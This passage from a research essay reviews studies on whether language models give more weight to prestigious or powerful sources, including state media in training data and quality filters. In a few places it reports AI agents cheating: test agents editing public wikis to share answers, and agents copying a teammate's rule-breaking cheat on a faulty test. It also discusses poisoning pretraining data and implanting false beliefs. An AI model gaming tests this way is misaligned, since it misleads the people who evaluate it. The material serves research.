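Later experiments come closer to testing the role of prestige by showing models what other models do. These models are usually agents, meaning that they act over several steps, often with tools or in teams. The experiments put the other agents' behavior in the prompt and leave the model's parameters unchanged, so they can show how a trained model responds to status, but not whether training on an admired actor's behavior would change the Assistant.

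One population of agents outside the laboratory behaved much as expected for $k = 1$. In May and June 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on timed questions discovered that they could edit some small public wikis and used them to share answers. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, reconstructed what each agent could see before it wrote. A page with a fifth of the recent edits attracted about a fifth of newcomers' choices. Agents also built their usernames from pieces of recent usernames, and a simulation with only copying and occasional invention reproduced how common each piece became.

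De Marzo and colleagues also separated visibility from popularity. Among pages with similar numbers of past authors, a page with ten lines in the list of recent edits was eight times as likely to attract a newcomer as a page with one. Among equally visible pages, having a few past authors raised the chance by a factor of about 2.3, but having more, up to fifty, raised it no further. This is weak evidence against prestige bias, because half of the usernames were active for two hours or less, which gave the agents little chance to earn a reputation.

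Whether a model copies an act can depend more on what others think of the act than on who did it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. When a shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent of agents cheated, compared with 4 percent when the record held only honest work. Copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when one added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another comparison, showing agents a working cheat with no author raised cheating from 4 to 12 agents out of 60, and crediting it to an accepted teammate made no further difference. Vaid did not vary the teammates' rank, so the experiments measure the effect of approval but not of status.

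LLM agents do not reliably copy successful agents, even when they can see who succeeds. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026), groups of sixteen agents searched a grid for the highest payoff, and each agent saw three neighbors' choices and results. A neighbor's payoff had little effect on whether an agent copied that neighbor. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), new agents learned from successful ones, but only because the experimenters gave them the survivors' strategies.

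Data on which agents others pay attention to is also hard to interpret. On MoltBook, a social network for AI agents, agents with more karma (a reputation score) have more followers, with a correlation of 0.43, according to *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026). But having more followers may lead to more karma, and following an agent is different from copying it. *From Solo to Social Learning* (2026) found that agents mostly observed a few of their peers, but the list of peers was always in the same order, so the agents may have favored certain positions in the list.

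Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested group membership and credentials. They showed 12 models a question along with the same wrong answer from seven peers. The models switched to that answer 13.3 percent of the time when the peers had no label, 16.7 percent when the peers belonged to the model's own group and 7.6 percent when they belonged to another. This similarity bias appeared even with meaningless groups called Blue and Green, and swapping the colors gave nearly the same results. Asking the models to reason before answering removed most of the effect of group membership. Credentials had a somewhat larger effect: the models switched 19.6 percent of the time when the peers were labeled "safety-aligned" and 6.2 percent when they were labeled as not safety-aligned. Such a label mainly suggests that a source is reliable, so this effect could be learned trust.

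Norms, unlike these questions, often have no correct answer. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito et al., 2026) distinguishes conforming to be right from conforming to fit in, and observes that most research on models has covered only the former. An exception is *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026), in which agents discussed workplace rules, drinking customs and other norms that they were instructed to oppose in private. Across eight models, 64 to 94 percent of these agents failed to object in public. The strength of the authority behind the norm, from a weak signal among peers to an order from the top, made no significant difference. Varying authority in this way is closer to a test of dominance than of prestige. The study may also have missed an effect of authority, because agents were instructed to fit in and conformity was already so high that it had little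 room to rise.

The most direct test of status is Barkett's master's thesis, *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026). Two copies of the same model rated movie reviews, saw each other's ratings and then revised their own. Barkett labeled one copy "senior expert and team leader" and the other "junior trainee". The junior copy moved toward its partner's rating in 59 percent of trials, and the senior copy did so in 24 percent. When Barkett paired a stronger model with a weaker one and gave the weaker one the senior label, the gap disappeared, and each deferred about 75 percent of the time.

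Since the two copies were identical, the difference must come from the labels. But the senior label implies both expertise and authority, so it mixes prestige with dominance. Each copy was also given a rank, and a model told that it is a junior trainee may defer because it is playing that role. To test whether the partner's standing affects the Assistant's behavior, an experimenter would have to vary the partner's label and give the model itself no rank.

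## How much of the training text powerful institutions supply

A powerful institution can influence even a model with no prestige bias (a $k$ of 1) by supplying a large part of the text the model learns from. For example, a government that controls its press could write one article about its bridge lawsuit and have forty newspapers print it. An institution also gains influence if a developer's filters keep more of its writing than of other people's.

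The most detailed evidence concerns China. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) reports six linked studies of how state-controlled news gets into training data and how it affects models.

### How much state media the data contains

Waight and colleagues searched for copies of what they call state-coordinated media in the roughly 189 million Chinese documents of CulturaX, an open training dataset made from web pages. They used two collections of Chinese news. One contains 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government, according to earlier work by some of the same researchers. The other contains 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

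The study compared two texts by listing every run of five words in each and measuring the overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. A score of 0.2 or more counted as a match. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86 percent of the pairs involved copying, either from each other or from a common source, and the other judged that 95 percent did.

About 3.1 million documents (1.64 percent) matched, 41 times as many as the dataset contains from Chinese Wikipedia's website. The share ranged from 3.28 to 23.98 percent among documents that mention particular political leaders or institutions, and was close to the overall rate among documents about soccer or the weather.

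Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, compared with 8 percent of all Chinese documents. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the researchers' list of such sites was incomplete. But the ten domains with the most matches included the websites of a biotechnology company and a machine manufacturer, as well as a site for reading fiction. Most matching pages repeated only part of a state text, often alongside unrelated material. Waight and colleagues think the matches occur mainly because standard official wording spreads across the Chinese internet, even where nobody has ordered a site to print it.

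Counting pages by web address misses these copies. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) used addresses to find 118 million state media pages in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two large open training datasets. State outlets supplied 0.2 percent of the Chinese pages, about an eighth of the share that Waight and colleagues found by matching text. Copying probably explains much of this gap, though the two teams also used different datasets and lists of outlets.

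Li and colleagues use "state media" for both editorially independent public broadcasters, such as the BBC, and outlets whose content a government controls. Both kinds can supply a large part of the text in languages with few web pages. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

| Language | Pages from state media (%) | Part of those from controlled outlets (%) | Controlled outlets' share of all pages (%) |
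|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8 | 58.5 | 10.4 |
| Belarusian | 7.8 | 59.9 | 4.7 |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0 | 95.5 | 6.7 |
| Māori | 6.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Arabic | 5.3 | 83.3 | 4.4 |

A high figure for controlled outlets can include text from several governments, because the label covers the outlets of any state, including American government broadcasters such as Radio Free Asia. The Uyghur pages may therefore contain opposing accounts of the same events.

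State media made up 0.36 percent of English pages in 2013 and 0.19 percent in 2025. Over the same period, the share of those state media pages that came from controlled outlets rose from 39 to 93 percent, mostly because independent outlets declined. As a share of all English pages, independent outlets fell from about 0.22 to 0.01 percent, while controlled outlets rose only from about 0.14 to 0.18 percent. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp change after 2024 to publishers blocking the programs that collect web pages, which independent outlets did far more often than controlled ones. These figures use the 2025 labels of outlets as controlled or independent for every year. With the 2022 labels, the controlled share rose similarly, from 33 to 82 percent.

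Waight and colleagues also expect the economics of news publishing to favor state media. State outlets have had fewer financial problems than independent ones and often make their articles free to read, while newspapers such as the *New York Times* are suing to stop AI companies from using theirs without payment. Censorship raises a government's share further, even if the government publishes nothing more. If 24 of every 100 pages about a leader repeat state text and censors delete half of the other 76, the state's share rises to 24 out of 62, or 39 percent.

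Governments also differ greatly in how much they publish for foreigners. Li and colleagues collected 215,984 English articles from state-controlled Russian outlets and 4,066 from state-controlled Ukrainian ones, a ratio of about 53 to one. In the two countries' own languages, the ratio was less than two to one. The Russian articles in English covered topics far from Ukraine, such as the Libyan civil war. One Russian article said that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while a Ukrainian one said that Russia had annexed it.

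These counts all come from open datasets, but the companies behind the most popular models keep their training data secret. Waight and colleagues tested those models for memorized text. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media, gave each model the first ten words, and checked whether it produced something close to the rest. Depending on the model, it did so for 3 to almost 10 percent of the phrases. The rates for common phrases from other Chinese web pages were no higher.

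The state phrases were not simply easier to guess. In a sample of web text, 44 percent of openings from ordinary pages had only one continuation, compared with 6 percent of those from state media. The commercial models had therefore almost certainly seen state-coordinated text in training, though the test can't show how much.

### What the text does to a model

To measure the effect of this text, Waight and colleagues used Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen little Chinese. They continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents. The first set was scripted news. The second was unscripted news from the same group of 46 state-controlled newspapers, with similar topics, years and lengths. The third was general web text from CulturaX, excluding documents that resembled state-coordinated media.

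Each version of the model had extra pretraining on up to 64,000 examples. The researchers then trained all of them to answer questions, using the same mostly English instructions. They asked each version 144 questions in Chinese about China, and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer was more favorable to the Chinese government than the answer from a model without the extra pretraining.

After training on 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model gave the more favorable answer almost 80 percent of the time. Training on unscripted news or general web text also made its answers more favorable, but less so. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on general web text answered yes. The version trained on unscripted news answered no and described the political system as a hybrid. The version trained on scripted news called China a democratic country.

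The results were similar with Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model. They were weaker when the researchers translated the question-answering instructions into Chinese, so later training can offset part of the effect. The experiment may exaggerate what happens in a commercial model, because the state news was the last text the model was trained on before it learned to answer questions. Models tend to retain recent material better.

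The state's standing may have played a part in this even though few copies of its text are on official sites. Developers normally leave web addresses out of the training text, so a model could learn that a page came from the state only from the text itself, which sometimes names the source. For example, one passage that a Claude model could complete from memory, about Xi's New Year address for 2018, still had its credit to Xinhua, the state news agency. Waight and colleagues did not count how many of the matching pages kept such a credit. A model might also recognize official prose by its stock phrases.

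The standing of the people the articles describe could matter as well as the standing of the source. The articles are partly by the Chinese government and also about it, and they praise its leaders by name. Removing every credit to Xinhua would hide the source's standing but not the standing the articles give those leaders.

The comparison between scripted and unscripted news is better controlled. Both came from the same newspapers, so the standing of the publisher or its owner can't explain why scripted news had the larger effect. The author's standing could in principle explain it, because central authorities wrote the scripts and newspaper staff wrote the rest. But the model would have to tell the two authors apart, and the state often conceals its authorship.

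A simpler explanation is that the two kinds of article say different things. Officials write scripts to promote the government, and the researchers could match topics only in broad categories such as local politics. Scripts also repeat the same wording, and Krestnikov's experiments with mathematics problems suggest that models learn consistent claims more readily than inconsistent ones. To isolate the effect of the author's standing, an experimenter would have to train models on identical articles with different bylines.

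The experiment also measured only how favorably a model describes a government, not whether it adopts that government's behavior.

### Whether commercial models show the same slant

Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model on different data, but they can compare its answers across languages, since a model relies more on Chinese text when it answers in Chinese. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English, translated the answers so that both were in one language, and asked nine research assistants which was more favorable to its subject. For questions about China, the assistants chose the answer originally in Chinese 75.3 percent of the time. For questions about other countries, they did so 52.8 percent of the time, about what guessing would give.

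The researchers then compared more systems, using language models as judges. The answer to the Chinese prompt was more favorable to China in 68.8 percent of cases for Claude 3 Sonnet and 88.2 percent for the larger Claude 3 Opus. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, the figures were 72.6 and 84.0 percent. The pattern also appeared in answers to 952 questions about Xi or the Chinese Communist Party that real people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

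The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its main language. Where the press was least free, models tended to answer more favorably about the country in its own language than in English. Where the press was most free, answers in the local language were about as favorable as those in English, or slightly less so. Questions about the United States or China did not show this tendency, so the models were not just more positive about everything in those languages. Waight and colleagues have since replicated the memorization test and the comparisons by language and country on the newest models available when the article appeared.

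The comparison isn't evidence of prestige bias, because control of the press is a form of dominance and the researchers did not measure how much people admire each government. It is also only a correlation, and countries without a free press differ from others in many ways. Some of the difference between languages probably comes from text that no official wrote, since ordinary Chinese web pages also made Llama 2 more favorable to China. Developers may also train their models differently in different languages.

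A government can influence a model more directly if it regulates the developer. Waight and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese company, gave answers more favorable to China than GPT-4o did for 99 percent of the prompts. That gap is larger than any difference between languages, though the two models also had different training data.

Research on English political text also suggests that models repeat views that are common in their training data. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) sampled documents from six datasets used to train three families of open models. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all six, by factors from 1.66 to about 6.3. The study then compared the documents' positions on eight issues, such as migration and the welfare state, with the models' responses to 239 statements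 from European voting guides. The average correlation between a model's positions and those of its training data was 0.88.

A frequency effect would produce this result, but the evidence is weaker than the correlation suggests. The comparison covers only eight issues, and the result for one model, Pythia, was not statistically significant. The positions in the pretraining datasets were also very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, so a model would probably match another model's training data almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues also classified documents by the views in them rather than by who wrote them, so their figures don't measure how much of the text came from powerful institutions.

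State media can also reach a model after training, when the model searches for documents before answering. Li and colleagues asked four models which country various disputed territories belong to, and gave them articles from state media or from Wikipedia. The Wikipedia articles increased agreement with Wikipedia's account in seven of eight setups. The state media articles reduced agreement with Wikipedia's account in eight of sixteen setups and increased it in two. Answers differed most between languages when a question in, say, Russian came with only the Russian state's English-language articles. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may be better at detecting a one-sided set of documents.

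### What the filters keep

Much of the raw web is spam, menus and garbled text, so developers filter it before training. For GPT-3, released in 2020, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish unfiltered web pages from a reference collection of Wikipedia articles, books and pages linked from Reddit. OpenAI then kept mainly the web pages that looked like the reference collection. A filter like this can favor high-status authors without any information about their status, if they write more like an encyclopedia than other people do.

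*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) recreated this filter and applied it to articles from American high school newspapers. Articles were more likely to pass if they came from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. The filter's scores did not correspond to other measures of quality, such as factual accuracy or literary awards. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested ten filters on 10.3 million websites whose creators had described themselves. Some of the quality filters in effect selected pages by topic, and filters meant to keep only English also removed English pages from some parts of the world.

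In the bridge example, suppose the national government publishes 1,000 pages of polished press releases about its lawsuit, and town councils publish 1,000 pages about mediation. If a filter keeps 60 percent of the government's pages and 10 percent of the councils', the model trains on 600 government pages and 100 council pages. It would recommend court 86 percent of the time even with a $k$ of 1.

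Newer filters combine several steps. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) describes the filters behind Dolma 3, a recent open dataset. They apply simple rules on matters such as length and repetition, then a language check, then a learned quality score with a different passing mark for each topic. Separate passing marks should reduce how much the score favors some topics over others. It is an open question whether the score still favors writing from wealthier places. The question is important because the filters discard so much text. In a test on web pages with reader comments, only about 7 percent passed every step.

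Even rules that seem neutral could favor some institutions. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Latvian company Tilde built a model for 34 European languages. Among other rules, Tilde dropped documents with fewer than 50 words and those in which more than 11 percent of the characters were digits. A town council's minutes, full of dates and sums of money, might exceed the digit limit more often than a ministry's press release. Tilde also repeated the text of smaller languages up to 2.5 times to balance the data, which multiplies the influence of any broadcaster that supplies much of the text in a small language.

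Developers can also filter out a powerful institution's text. Tilde's team blocked a list of websites linked to Russian propaganda and disinformation, many of them banned in the European Union. They still found pro-Russian and anti-Ukrainian material in the remaining data, as one would expect if state text spreads in Russian as it does in Chinese. They then used a statistical method to sort the Russian documents into 200 topics and deleted the topics whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, which removed about 5 percent of the documents. Because this filter selected by topic, it presumably also removed some Russian writing against the war. A developer who wanted to remove only the state's text could instead match passages against known state text, as Waight and colleagues did, but would need a good collection of it.

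It is uncertain how much filtering changes the overall balance. Ceron and colleagues studied pretraining datasets that had been curated to different degrees. On every issue, the datasets all leaned the same way politically, though some leaned more strongly than others on a few issues, such as economic policy. But a filter could replace many obscure writers with a few prominent ones without changing the balance of left and right.

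The text that developers choose for post-training can be more one-sided than the web. In the data for OLMo 3, an open model, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.8 to 1 in the main pretraining set and 6.3 to 1 in the supervised fine-tuning set, although a smaller share of the fine-tuning data was political. Selecting this text gives an AI company an unusual kind of influence over its own model, because the company does not have to compete with the rest of the web.

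### Firms and celebrities

No comparable figures seem to exist for firms or celebrities. State media is easier to count because researchers have lists of outlets and, for China, a large collection of scripted articles. A company's text is more scattered, appearing in press releases, advertisements, product pages and news stories that borrow from all three. The method that Waight and colleagues used would also work for companies. A researcher could collect a firm's press releases and search a training dataset for pages that share long runs of words with them.

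Limited evidence suggests that text about firms has similar effects. Graf and colleagues found that small models favored one company over its rival after pretraining on data that included a little added text praising that company. Waight and colleagues think their argument applies to any large institution, including companies and religious groups. In a smaller study of official vaccine schedules, they found signs that public health agencies also influence models.

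An institution can be expected to have the most influence when it produces a lot of one kind of content, phrases its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that has little other text and few speakers elsewhere. None of these conditions requires the institution to be admired. A multinational firm's press office may meet the first two, but it often writes in English, where its releases compete with a vast amount of other text. The same firm could have more influence through releases in Icelandic or Latvian.

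How much text celebrities write is probably the wrong thing to measure, because other people write most of the text about them. A film star might appear in a million pages without having written any. Counting her mentions would not show how often the text presents her behavior as something to copy, because many of those pages would be gossip or criticism.

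## Whether models learn more from credible sources

Counting pages measures how much text an institution supplies, but not how much each page influences a model. A page from a national statistics office might change a model more than the same words on an anonymous blog. If so, trusted institutions would have more influence than their share of the text suggests.

Trust in a source concerns the writer of a document, while prestige bias concerns the actor the document describes. A source can also be reliable without being admired. For example, most people believe a train timetable, though few admire its publisher.

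### How training could make a source count for more

The training loss doesn't depend on a document's source, but earlier documents can still affect how much a model learns from a later one. Suppose an engineering bulletin gives the opening dates of hundreds of bridges, and news articles about anniversaries later mention the same dates. A model that has learned the dates from the bulletin will predict the articles better. If a newsletter usually gets the dates wrong, learning from it will make the model's predictions worse. Training therefore favors parameters that use the bulletin's claims and not the newsletter's. It is less obvious that this should affect how much the model learns from the bulletin's next issue.

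One way it could do so involves gradients. The gradient of the loss on a document is the direction in parameter space in which that loss rises fastest, and each training step moves the parameters the opposite way. Let $L_d$ be the loss on a document that states a fact, $L_q$ the loss on a question that depends on the fact, and $\eta$ the size of the step. One step on the document changes the loss on the question by about

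$$\Delta L_q \approx -\eta \, \nabla L_q \cdot \nabla L_d$$

Training on a document lowers the loss on a question most when the gradients of the two losses point the same way. Suppose both gradients have length 1 and the step size is 0.1. If the cosine of the angle between them is 0.3, training on the document lowers the loss on the question by 0.03. If the cosine is 0.1, the loss falls by 0.01. A model could therefore learn to predict two documents equally well even though one had three times as much effect on its answers.

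### Two tags and two stages of training

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, showed that ordinary training can lead a model to learn more from reliable sources. They call this implicit meta-learning because the model learns something about how to learn, although nobody designed the training for that purpose. An early version dates from 2023.

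The experiment used facts about 4,000 famous people, with random strings in place of most of their names. A "definition" linked a string to a person, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "xyz" stands for Cleopatra and "qwerty" is a tag that represents a source. There were two tags, both random strings, so the model could not have known anything about them beforehand.

In the first stage, the researchers fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on definitions mixed with questions and answers. The answers always fit the definitions with the reliable tag and never fit those with the unreliable tag. For example, if a definition with the reliable tag identified "xyz" as Cleopatra, the answer to what xyz did was "Queen". Definitions and questions were in separate documents, so the model had to connect them itself.

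In the second stage, the model trained on definitions of new strings, without any questions or answers. Nothing in this stage showed which tag was reliable. The researchers then asked about the new strings and scored the answers as if every new definition were true. The model answered more accurately when the definition had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 repetitions, and it was larger when the question asked for the name behind a string. The model had learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well, with practically the same training loss, but it made more use of those with the reliable tag when answering questions.

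The researchers also varied how reliable the tags were in the first stage. When half the definitions with each tag were true, the model ignored the tags. When 95 percent of the definitions with the good tag were true and 95 percent of those with the bad tag were false, the model absorbed the good tag's few false definitions more than the bad tag's few true ones.

Measurements of the gradients fit the explanation above. After the first stage, the gradients of definitions the model had not yet trained on aligned better with those of the matching questions when the definitions carried the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tried to identify which tag had introduced a string from the model's internal activity as it answered a question. They could not do so in their standard setup, so the model probably wasn't retrieving the source when it answered. They do not regard the explanation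 as settled. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes the same effect at a higher level, as an inference from the training data about how reliable each source is.

The researchers used only artificial data. They found the effect in several families of language model and in an image classifier. When they compared models of different sizes, the effect first became noticeable at about a billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. It disappeared when the person's name came before the random string.

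One result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model had learned to trust the reliable tag. When the second stage included a tag the model had never seen, the model named the people behind that tag's strings more accurately than those behind the reliable tag's. The researchers could not explain this, and it did not happen when they combined the two stages into one. Perhaps the model had mainly learned to discount the unreliable source. That would not lead it to favor a powerful ministry over an obscure council if neither had a record of being wrong.

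### Other markers of useful text

*Taken out of context* (2023) used invented news sources instead of random tags. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 fictitious chatbots, and two sources, "TechNews" and "BusinessNews", described each chatbot differently. For 40 of the chatbots, a further description without a source agreed with one of the two. The researchers then asked the model about the other 20. When the unsourced descriptions had agreed with TechNews for 75 percent of the 40 chatbots, the model gave TechNews's description 92 percent of the time, compared with the 75 percent expected if it had merely reproduced the proportions. When the two sources were equally reliable, it gave TechNews's description 60 percent of the time.

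A marker can also identify text that is useful for reasons other than truth. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) trained models on invented biographies. One eighth of the text described people who appeared 100 times each, and the rest described people from a pool so large that few appeared twice. The rest was junk, because facts about a person who never reappears do not help predict later text. This junk reduced the amount of useful knowledge the models stored by up to a factor of 20. Adding a special token as a marker before every useful biography reduced that loss to a factor of two. When each person appeared 300 times instead of 100, the marker eliminated the loss. The models needed no prior knowledge of what the marker meant.

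A page's address is the closest thing to such a marker on the real web. Addresses help a model group documents, and Gao and colleagues suggested that they may also teach it to prioritize useful sources. Later work does not settle whether this happens. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that addresses sped up pretraining but explicit quality scores did not. *Beyond URLs* (2025) then found that finely graded quality scores do help, while coarse ones make no noticeable difference. If the main benefit came from distinguishing good documents from bad ones, even a coarse score should have helped somewhat. These experiments measured how quickly models learned, but did not test whose claims a model adopts when sources disagree.

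With enough training, a marker can have a very large effect. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, fine-tuned a model on documents about thousands of false facts, each document preceded by its fact inside a special tag. They then put new false facts in the tag in the prompt. On simple questions, the model treated these as its own knowledge 86 percent of the time, up from 9 percent before the training. Because the new facts were in the prompt, the experiment shows how strongly a model can rely on a marker, not how much it learns from a marked document.

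### Formal and well-spelled text

Most text has no reliable tag, but a model could still use its style as a cue. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and gave each one two conflicting versions of their birth date, birthplace, university, major and employer. For each person, they wrote five short biographies with one set of facts in one style, and five with the other set in another style. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on all the biographies and checked which version of each fact the model assigned a higher probability. A model unaffected by style would favor each version half the time.

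| Style | Rival style | Model favored the first style's version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | Novel | 63.9 |
| Scientific report | Novel | 61.8 |
| Newspaper | Social media | 60.7 |
| Correct spelling | Poor spelling | 59.5 |
| Scientific report | Social media | 59.1 |
| Newspaper | Scientific report | 50.3 |

The largest of these figures corresponds to a $k$ of about 1.8 in the formula for $s$, with style in place of standing. As with the mathematics problems, it reflects rankings, not what the model would generate. The preference for newspapers over novels was strongest for birth dates, at 80 percent, and weakest for employers, at 55 percent. The preference was just as strong when the test statements were in the style of a novel, so it was not simply a preference for text that resembled the test. Two Chinese models showed similar preferences in Chinese, and larger models in one family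 preferred newspaper style over social media style more strongly than smaller ones did.

Formal text might just be easier to learn from. One of the novel-style biographies begins "Once upon a time, specifically on October 22, 1803", which surrounds the date with distracting words. Misspellings can also break a word into unusual tokens. Even when sources did not conflict, the model learned faster from newspaper and scientific styles and ended up answering more questions correctly.

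But ease of learning can't be the whole explanation, because Li, Cao and colleagues reversed the preference without changing the styles. For some of the people, they added biographies in a neutral style, each agreeing with one of the two versions. When half agreed with the newspaper version and half with the novel version, the model's preference for newspapers almost vanished, even for people without added biographies. When nine out of ten agreed with the novel version, the model came to prefer novels.

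The same method created preferences between invented newspapers. The model came to favor whichever group of newspapers agreed with most of the other text, and the more lopsided the agreement, the stronger the preference. It could also learn that issues of a newspaper numbered below 1,000 were more reliable than later ones. The position of the newspaper's name seems to matter. The model's internal representations separated the two groups when the name came at the start of a biography, but not when it came at the end. A language model processes text from left to right, so a name at the end cannot affect how it processes what came before.

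A claim can agree with most of the training text and still be false. A government can create this agreement by getting its account of events onto thousands of websites, and its name and official style could then become signs of reliability. Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise a similar concern about conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, which can also seem consistent with much other text.

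A model can even rate an official account as more probable than any rival without giving its source extra weight. Suppose half of all pages repeat the official account and the other half are divided equally among four rival accounts. A model that reproduces these proportions gives the official account a probability of 50 percent and each rival 12.5 percent, so the official account wins every paired comparison. Krestnikov warns that comparing statements in pairs has this flaw whenever one side's errors take many forms. The experiments on style avoid this flaw because each style had only one version of every fact.

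### Famous institutions

A document can also look credible because it mentions well-known people or institutions. Slocum and colleagues tested this in October 2025. They took documents they had already used to implant false beliefs in a model and had another model make small changes to them. One version replaced all the invented people and institutions with real, highly credible ones. Another used believable invented names, a third removed every affiliation and other marker of credibility, and a fourth replaced technical terms with everyday language.

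The names did not strongly affect how firmly the trained models held the false beliefs. Rewriting the documents in everyday language weakened the beliefs somewhat on some tests, especially one that used highly technical descriptions. This could reflect the formality preference, or the model may have had trouble connecting the plain documents with the technical test. The rewriting also tended to make the documents more generic, so the cause is uncertain.

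The content of the documents mattered much more. In a separate comparison, belief rose when a set of poor documents was made more consistent with the implanted story or stated it more directly. Making the documents more realistic, for example by removing placeholders such as "[Name Here]", had much less effect. The claim's plausibility also mattered. On most tests, the probability that the model gave to the false answer before training accounted for nearly 60 percent of the variation in how well the belief took hold.

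This is evidence against a general tendency to learn more from documents that mention famous institutions. But the documents all supported the same claim, so a prestigious source never contradicted an obscure one. *Story Imprinting* points out this difference when discussing its finding that a model adopted more of the moral beliefs of characters from elite universities. The test also used 40,000 documents. Slocum and colleagues found that 10,000 were usually enough to implant the more plausible facts, so there may have been little room for a famous name to increase the effect. A more sensitive test would use fewer documents and have a famous institution and an unknown one make conflicting claims.

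Alongside this result, *Story Imprinting* also cites *Negation neglect* by Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026), which is about models that fail to learn negations in training. A model that can miss an explicit statement that a claim is false could easily miss a hint about who is making the claim.

### Why a tag can matter more than a famous name

The tags, styles and famous names differed in how well they predicted accuracy. In the main experiment with tags, the reliable tag came before hundreds of statements, and all of them were correct. Few cues in ordinary text are such good predictors. A famous name is a much weaker one, because rumors, advertisements and satire also mention famous institutions. Even if a model has learned that NASA employs experts, a mention of NASA may not help it predict whether a page agrees with other pages.

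Style is a better guide, because it runs through a whole document and comes from whoever wrote it. But it doesn't closely follow power or admiration. A small scientific society writes as formally as a ministry, while a film star's posts may read like anyone else's. A preference for formal writing would favor the society and the ministry over the star, even if she has far more admirers than either.

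The preference also makes little difference when one actor gets far more coverage than another. If forty articles cover the bridge lawsuit and one covers mediation, a $k$ of 1.8 raises the lawsuit's share only from 97.6 to 98.6 percent.

Models may still be influenced by a famous name in the prompt. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that models favor claims credited to governments and newspapers in the prompt, although repeating a claim from a less credible source can reverse this. A model can identify which sources people consider credible without having learned more from them during training.

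### From facts to norms

The experiments on tags, style and famous institutions all used factual claims, and Slocum and colleagues say their work does not cover beliefs about norms. Other documents can confirm or contradict a birth date, but they can only agree or disagree with advice to try mediation before going to court, because there is no correct value to compare it with. If most writers recommend what a lawyers' association recommends, the association's guidance will help predict what they write, and a model could learn to give that guidance more weight. This would favor sources that express the prevailing view, but would not help an admired reformer whose advice nearly everyone rejects.

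Trusting a report of what different actors did also gives a model no reason to imitate one of them over another. Suppose a reliable newspaper reports that the government sued its contractor and that the town council used a mediator. A model that trusts the newspaper should become more certain that both events happened, but no more inclined to recommend a lawsuit over mediation. Trust is more likely to matter when an institution states a norm itself, for example in a code of conduct or official guidance on contracts.

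A model that learns more from credible sources would still have to act on what it learned. In *Taken out of context*, even the smallest models could recall descriptions of how a chatbot behaves, such as that it answers in German, but acting on them was much harder. After training on varied paraphrases, the largest GPT-3 model did so 17 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for a model without that training. The paper also reports early tests of whether a model would act on the more reliable source's description, but the results were inconclusive. Newer models may do better.

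The two-stage method could test this. In the first stage, an experimenter would invent two professional bodies and write documents in which people's behavior usually matches the guidance of one and not the other. In the second, the two bodies would give conflicting advice about contractors who abandon a job. The experimenter would then ask the Assistant about such a contractor without naming either body. If the Assistant favored the advice of the body whose guidance had usually matched people's behavior, implicit meta-learning would extend to norms. Neither body would have any admirers, so prestige could not explain the result. A further version could give admirers to the other body, to test whether prestige or trust has more influence.

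## Preference for prestigious sources and people when answering

A model can favor admired actors in training only if it can identify them. Researchers can test this by changing only the stated status of a person or source in a prompt. Models respond to status in many such experiments, so they appear to meet this condition.

A model can meet this criterion without having learned more from high-status actors. Suppose it was trained on thousands of discussions in which people accept a ministry's figures and question a stranger's. It can learn through ordinary prediction that the ministry usually wins, and may then side with the ministry when a prompt contains a dispute. The model would be imitating the deference of ordinary people, which is common in the text, rather than the ministry's conduct. This could happen even if $k$ is exactly 1.

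### Conflicting facts

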